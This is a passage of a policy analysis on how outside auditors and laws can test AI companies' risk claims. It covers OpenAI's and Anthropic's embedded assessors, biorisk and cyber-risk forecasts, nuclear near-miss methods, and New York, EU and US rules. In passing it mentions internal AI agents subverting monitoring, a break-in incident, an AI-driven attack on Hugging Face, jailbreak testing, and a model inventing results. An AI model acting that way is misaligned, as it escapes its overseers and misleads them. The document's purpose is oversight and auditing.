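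Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the story, that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. Zvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

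Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed with the critics. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled asking colleagues why they were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. Zvi understands that OpenAI accused the three of sharing information improperly during work with outside assessors. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give current employees a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo.

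OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argues that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

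The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without asking permission. But Ahmad has a point about testing particular claims. An assessor with full logs, a random sample it draws itself and the power to run its own tests could refute any of Apollo's four claims without reading Slack messages. Conversations matter more for finding problems that aren't in the logs and that nobody thought to make a claim about. If OpenAI wants to keep the restrictions on conversations, it should at least let Apollo choose the transcripts.

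### Anthropic's arrangement

METR's six researchers at Anthropic use the company's own hardware and internal systems, which is closer to what both companies promised. It is too early to judge the results. As an example of what outside scrutiny has revealed, NPR's story on the November agreements cites a recent report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. That report covers the pace of research and doesn't test a risk rating.

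METR's earlier work with Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. METR reviewed the pilot sabotage report in October 2025 and the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, and tested the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents. The January break-in happened before the Opus 4.6 review, but an assessor reviewing a company's argument won't find an incident that the company hasn't found. Anthropic discovered the break-in only when it had to collect raw transcripts for METR. Requiring companies to hand over complete records may therefore be useful even before anyone outside reads them.

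Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company paused some training environments after the incidents and extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. The extension is welcome, but the earlier ratings relied on less complete monitoring, so if the next report contains more incidents, the cause could be worse behaviour or better detection. Anthropic could distinguish between the two by running the new monitors on a sample of old transcripts.

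### Assurance levels and audit cards

Readers need a way to tell a six-week visit from a thorough audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems in which the auditor has limited access, similar to most outside testing today. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper access and rely less on what the company says. Level 4 requires continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it strong enough to support an international agreement.

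The November agreements probably belong near the bottom of this scale. Apollo stays longer and has deeper access than assessors do in a typical pre-release test, but the project has an end date, and OpenAI selects many of the people and records Apollo sees. None of the four assessors could rule out that OpenAI was deliberately concealing information.

Audits given the same level can still differ, so it helps to publish their terms as well. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, proposes a standard disclosure with six parts: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what they had access to, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. METR's Hugging Face report already discloses most of this, including METR's free credits, the excluded questions and OpenAI's right to make cuts. An audit card for Apollo's third claim should also give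 its definition of subversion, the models and dates covered, the number of sessions searched, the measured sensitivity of the monitors, and who chose the sample.

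## Estimates of catastrophic misuse: what to check when the event is too rare to count

Forecasters have published probabilities that bear on an epidemic caused with AI's help, but no such epidemic is known to have happened. An auditor therefore can't check these estimates against real cases, as they could check a claim about a company's internal models by looking for a bad case in its logs. The auditor also can't wait to see whether the estimates are right, but can test many of the assumptions behind them.

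### The epidemic survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

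| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include protecting models against jailbreaks (tricks that defeat their restrictions) and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

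The median expert assigned a slightly higher risk to a model getting a high test score than to millions of people being able to make influenza virus, even though the latter would be far more dangerous. The figures are therefore probably less precise than they look.

The test-score condition has since been met. Working with the non-profit SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Most respondents had expected this after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts now imply a risk of 1.5%.

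But a later panel gave a lower estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that the institute ran after o3 had met the condition. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, so this isn't a clean test. Still, if a high score on the virology test multiplied the risk by five, the later panel's estimates should have shown some increase.

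### Why waiting can't settle it

Suppose the true annual probability is either 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 0.997 in one case and 0.985 in the other, so each quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would need this many quiet years to reach odds of ten to one:

ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

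A decade without an epidemic would do little to show which estimate is right, because it has a 97% chance of happening under the lower estimate and an 86% chance under the higher one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one, enough to cancel the evidence from about 133 years without one. But the later survey includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so an epidemic wouldn't show that AI had played any part. People might also disagree about whether humans had caused it, as they do about the origin of Covid-19. And AI models change every few months, so nobody will ever have 190 years of comparable data.

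### Splitting the estimate into links

The alternative is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and test each separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus without getting caught by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. Multiplying that probability by the number of deaths gives the expected harm.

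Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus like influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning.

| | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make such a virus | 1% | 11% |
| People who could do it without getting caught | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
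| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that probability | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that most of the added people are less likely to attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively.

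The share of people who would try is the hardest part of the estimate to check. Dividing the annual probability of an epidemic by the 20% chance that an attack causes one gives roughly one capable attack every 130 years without the AI and one every 20 years with it. Even failed attacks are therefore too rare to count. An auditor has to look at an earlier stage, for people who seek help and make no progress, because they should be much more common.

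AI companies publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports prove that a kind of misuse happens, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because the company chooses which cases to describe and rarely discloses how much use it searched. Most of the published cases involve hacking, fraud or propaganda. To test an estimate of how many people use AI to seek a biological weapon, a company would have to publish a yearly count of users whom human reviewers judged to be doing so, along with the number of users monitored and any changes in its detection methods.

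Access to materials is easier to test. Authorised researchers could place harmless test orders with suppliers of genetic material and publish the share that the suppliers' screening caught. Testers could also make a fixed number of attempts to defeat the safeguards on AI models and report how many succeeded. Professional testers may be more skilled than most attackers, so their success rate would be closer to a worst case than to an average. Experiments can't test the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so Righetti's range of 10% to 40% will probably remain a matter of judgement.

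### The laboratory trial

The link with the best evidence is how much AI helps a novice with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

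The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The later panel of forecasters had predicted these results, so their forecasts can be checked in the usual way.

| Group | Median forecast | Expected successes | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 27% | 21 | 4 | 0.19 |
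| Internet only | 12% | 9 | 5 | 0.55 |

Chance could easily explain the shortfall in the internet group but not the one in the AI group. The virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% from the superforecasters.

So few people finished the trial that the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

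The result is more informative about the threshold in Righetti's model. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so a gain of 10 points looks unlikely for these models and tasks. The comparison is rough because the trial did not involve influenza, most participants were undergraduates, and they had only eight weeks. Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors, so the trial is not an independent check on the model.

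AI may have had a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis combining all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

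AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

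The AI group in the trial had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists, but completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. This result weakens the case for the survey's 1.5%. A high score on a virology test is evidently a poor substitute for measuring what novices can do.

Testing one step also changed estimates of the overall risk. When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also learned each other's forecasts, so the trial may not explain the whole change. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

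That repeat is badly needed because the trial's 5.2% is out of date as an estimate of what novices could do now. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last few weeks, and developers have released several generations since. A repeat in 2026 would also test the forecasters' prediction of 7%.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen all the time, so estimates of how much AI adds to them should be easier to check. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic form:

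expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step, so small errors in the estimate for each step compound. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance. At 80% per step, that falls to 11%.

The researchers estimated each loss with no help from AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with a future system able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where both methods were available, the human experts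 expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but eight of the nine risk models could look very different with human estimates.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It lowered the expected loss in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled attackers. The other is a flaw in the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the range of possible losses by leaving out rare disasters. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, so the average is about $6 million. If a simulated expert agrees on the usual cost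 but leaves out the rare disaster, the average falls to $1 million, and AI appears to have cut the expected loss by five sixths.

Several of the inputs are now out of date. The "current" level of AI was a model that solved 55% of Cybench and an agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to defend the simulated experts' view that AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. The risk models also leave out such an attack, because they cover only human attackers who decide to use AI.

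The espionage result looks doubtful too. In November 2025, a month after the researchers set their inputs, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes invented results, which is the kind of problem described in the simulated experts' answers. The campaign shows that a capable group found the tool worth using, though one case isn't enough to show that AI has increased espionage overall.

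Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts. To make the results testable, they would have to publish expected numbers of attacks and losses for a particular year and name the data they would use to check them. Those data are poor because victims hide attacks and failed attempts often go unnoticed, and sources disagree widely about the same statistic. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, so a count of encryption attacks would fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

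Comparing different kinds of attack would avoid some of these problems. If AI helps amateur phishing most, phishing losses should grow faster than losses from attacks where AI helps little. A general improvement in reporting would raise reported losses for both and leave their ratio roughly unchanged. Investigators would still need evidence of how attackers used AI, since phishing might grow faster for other reasons.

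### What nuclear engineers learned from near misses

The nuclear industry faced the same problem of estimating the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which multiplied the probabilities of individual failures and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that it was impossible to tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The group recommended applying the study's methods to things that had gone wrong at working plants.

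In March 1979, before that work had begun in earnest, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its supply of cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and the core was badly damaged. American plants had then operated for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate implied about a 2% chance of such an accident by that point. The accident was a reason to doubt the estimate but too little evidence to replace it, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates.

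Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, got more out of the same years by studying near misses. They screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, meaning events that could have formed part of a serious accident. For each one they estimated p, the chance that it would have ended in severe core damage given what had already failed. In simplified form, the accident rate is then

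rate = Σ p / reactor-years of operation

An actual accident counted as 1, and a near miss with a one in a hundred chance of becoming one counted as 0.01. The result was 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that result.

The industry's Institute for Nuclear Power Operations argued that the estimate was 30 times too high (Minogue 1983, *Interim Research Information Letter 136*). Some of its complaints were reasonable, such as that the analysis used generic plant diagrams and gave operators too little credit for improvising. But the institute had added reactor-years from 1980 to 1982 to the denominator without adding the precursors from those years, which lowers the estimated rate regardless of how safe the plants are. It had also assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work, which makes sense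 when predicting future accidents but not when measuring how dangerous the plants had been.

| Estimate | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 (core melt) | 0.5 |
| Precursors, 1969 to 1979 | 17 to 45 |
| The same, revised after review | 13 to 35 |
| The industry's figure, from its factor of 30 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Average of published plant risk analyses | 3 |
| Precursors, 1980 to 1981 (preliminary) | 2.5 |

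Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, argued that the precursor results were consistent with the plant analyses if one left out the three worst events, since engineers had presumably fixed their causes. But a record that drops each failure once someone has fixed its cause will always make the present look safe, although the next accident may have a different cause. According to the preface to the precursor study, the estimate could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high.

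Minogue also considered the overall accident rate the least reliable result of the work and the list of important events the most reliable. The same is likely true of AI. Suppose that in one year companies and police find 20 people who got past a model's safeguards and obtained useful help with a biological weapon. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the annual risk from these people would be about 0.2%. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would be about 2%. The disputed estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% both fall within that range, and nobody can currently say which assumed chance is more accurate. But a record of how these 20 people got past the safeguards would be valuable whatever the total risk.

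A precursor programme for AI would need compulsory reports of near misses, a measure of use, and an agreed list of the ways a catastrophe could happen. The list may be a particular obstacle, because Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Estimates of p would also go out of date much faster for AI than for reactors, because attackers who find one jailbreak closed will try others, whereas equipment faults don't adapt to repairs.

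### Good safeguards or a low hazard?

If several years pass without an AI-assisted catastrophe, some people will conclude that the danger was exaggerated and others that the safeguards worked. Both explanations predict the same outcome. In the epidemic survey, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by default and at 0.4% if AI became very dangerous but strong safeguards were in place. It would take about 2,300 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the 0.3% figure over the 0.4% figure.

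The distinction matters because a company that mistakes good safeguards for a low hazard may remove the safeguards. Until it does, the two invented cases have the same outcome.

| | Many attempts, strong safeguards | Few attempts, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% | 10% |
| Successes with safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Successes without them | 1,000 | 10 |

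Counting blocked attempts would distinguish the two cases, since a company would block 999 in one and nine in the other. Human reviewers would have to exclude students, biologists and professional testers, and one person trying a hundred times should count once. The count would still understate how many attempts there would be without safeguards, because it would miss people the safeguards deterred.

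It would also miss successful attempts that nobody noticed. Two separate detection methods can help estimate how many there are. Suppose an automated filter finds 40 people seeking a biological weapon, a team that investigates suspicious accounts finds 30, and 20 people are on both lists. The filter caught two thirds of the people the team found, so if the methods are independent, its 40 are about two thirds of the total. The total is then about 60, of whom about 10 escaped both. But someone skilled enough to avoid the filter can probably avoid the investigators too, so the true number is likely to be higher.

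An experiment can measure the effect of safeguards directly. The laboratory trial switched off the classifiers, which was the right way to study the hazard. A future trial could add a third group that uses the same models with their normal safeguards on. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much the safeguards reduce the help that ordinary novices get, although determined attackers might get past them more often.

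Open-weight models provide a comparison outside the laboratory, because users can remove their safeguards. If people often did serious harm with open models but rarely with protected models of similar ability, that would suggest the safeguards work. If equally capable open models had been widely available for years and led to no harm, it would be more plausible that the hazard is low. The comparison is imperfect because open models attract people with bad intentions and their developers have no logs of how they are used. It would also take far too long for epidemics. Cybercrime is a better place to start, since there are enough attacks for investigators to record which model the attackers used and whether they had first tried a protected one.

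## What governments can require: New York City, the European Union and the United States

AI companies hold most of the records an auditor needs and can usually refuse to share them. Governments can compel disclosure, as US regulators did with robotaxi crashes, and can make audits a condition of doing business. New York City, the European Union and several American states now have laws on AI audits or disclosure. None of them clearly requires anyone to compare an earlier risk estimate with what later happened in use, though the EU's code of practice comes closest.

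### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

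impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 100 of 200 men (50%) and 70 of 200 women (35%), the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

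The city's rules require the audit to be based on data from real use unless there are too few for a statistically significant result. In that case, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why. The data can come from several employers, who can all rely on the same audit of a vendor's tool if each contributed its own data. A new user of the tool can rely on the audit without contributing any. The following invented example shows what pooling can hide.

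| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer A can post the 0.94, and a woman applying there has no way to learn that the company's own ratio is 0.70. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, so a vendor's claim that it does can go untested.

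For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion and largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs qualify. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that equally, but an employer that gets a bad result can also decide that its tool falls outside the law and post nothing.

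In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and compliance reviews. A compliance guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

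The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those employers are the most likely to be breaking the law. The department can't rely on complaints to find them, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them.

Local Law 144 produces some measurements of real use, but it doesn't test an estimate. Nobody has to state an expected ratio in advance, and employers don't have to explain why this year's ratio differs from last year's or from the vendor's sales material. An outsider could compare the ratios by saving each year's summary, but few employers post one.

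### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

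The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. After release, it must monitor the model, for example through user feedback and reports of flaws, and give independent evaluators free access for further testing. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined", it must update the report. For its most capable models, it must generally send an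 update every six months in any case.

The developer must send a first report of a serious incident involving a model within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The most useful requirement for testing an estimate is that developers write down what would undermine their argument that a model is acceptable. If a developer considered its model acceptable because users rarely get past the safeguards, and monitoring then showed that they often do, it would have to reopen its assessment and couldn't easily claim that the finding was irrelevant.

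But the developer makes this comparison itself. The code lets it rate the original risk in words, so the update may be no more informative than Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The public is entitled to a summary at most. Outside evaluators are supposed to take part in the tests before release, but a developer can skip them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

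### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

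The Commission could use these powers to check an estimate properly. It could request a developer's monitoring records and publish them alongside the estimate from the model report, though the Act doesn't require it to. Evaluating the model alone would be a poor substitute for the monitoring records.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Each year these services must assess the systemic risks from their design and use, including risks to mental health and to minors, and pay an independent firm to audit their compliance. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that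 depends on the result. The company must then publish its risk assessment and the audit report, with confidential parts removed.

These audits test whether the company assessed its risks properly. The auditor can ask how the company judged how likely each risk was, but doesn't have to compare last year's assessment with what happened afterwards.

The Act's data access rules could allow outside researchers to do the counting. Since October 2025, researchers at universities and other research organisations have been able to apply for a designated service's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator decides on each application, usually Ireland's because most of the large companies have their European headquarters there. The company can ask for changes if the request would endanger security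 or trade secrets, but it doesn't choose the researchers or the question. In that respect, the researchers are more independent than any of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

ChatGPT's users could benefit only if the Commission designates the service. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. The duties would begin four months after a designation. If the designation covered only search, the company could argue that researchers had no right to data on conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search the web, which probably include most conversations with people in distress.

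### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

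New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it closely resembles SB 53, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Fathom complains that this leaves developers "grading their own homework".

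These duties produce two of the things a check needs, a dated statement about risk and a record of incidents, but they don't require anyone to compare the two. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption is fair because penalising every wrong forecast would encourage developers to publish only vague ones. But it also means that developers don't have to disclose when an honest estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

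### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a US House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would sort developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over three years. Each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
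| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance with it, and report on the risk from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the verifier's assessment.

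"Good enough" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the annual probability of the catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes, but at 3% the loss is $30 billion and it fails. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic misuse can easily differ by that much, yet the bill doesn't require the verifier to write down the probability it used.

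The bill would still do more than any of the state laws to make someone revisit an earlier judgement. If new information convinces a verifier that its finding of adequate safety is "no longer valid", the verifier would have to tell the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days. The department could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. Neither provision would require a routine comparison with actual use, because the first depends on the verifier noticing a problem and the second on the department ordering an assessment.

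The verifier's incentives are also flawed. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer was to blame for not making them. A verifier that discovers its own mistake has no such defence, so it could lose its business for making a report that the law requires. The department could reduce the problem by treating verifiers that promptly correct their own mistakes more leniently than those whose mistakes are found by others, but the text would have to allow this.

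### What it would pre-empt, and where it stands

The bill introduced in the US House of Representatives would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still protect minors from chatbots and regulate those who use AI. Local Law 144 would probably survive because its duties fall on employers.

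The bill could leave a gap between the state duties and the federal ones. It gives no later starting date for pre-emption, so the state duties would lapse on enactment. The Commerce Department would then have six months to set up incident reporting, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and obtain a first audit. Verifiers might take another year or so after the first licence. AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside auditing, supports the bill but wants the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

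The bill had not become law by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. The full text wasn't yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

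Unpassed bills lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. At a debate on 1 December, two of the three speakers, a Republican state legislator from Utah and the head of a privacy group, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

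President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's actions over the past year was a statute.

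### The White House accord

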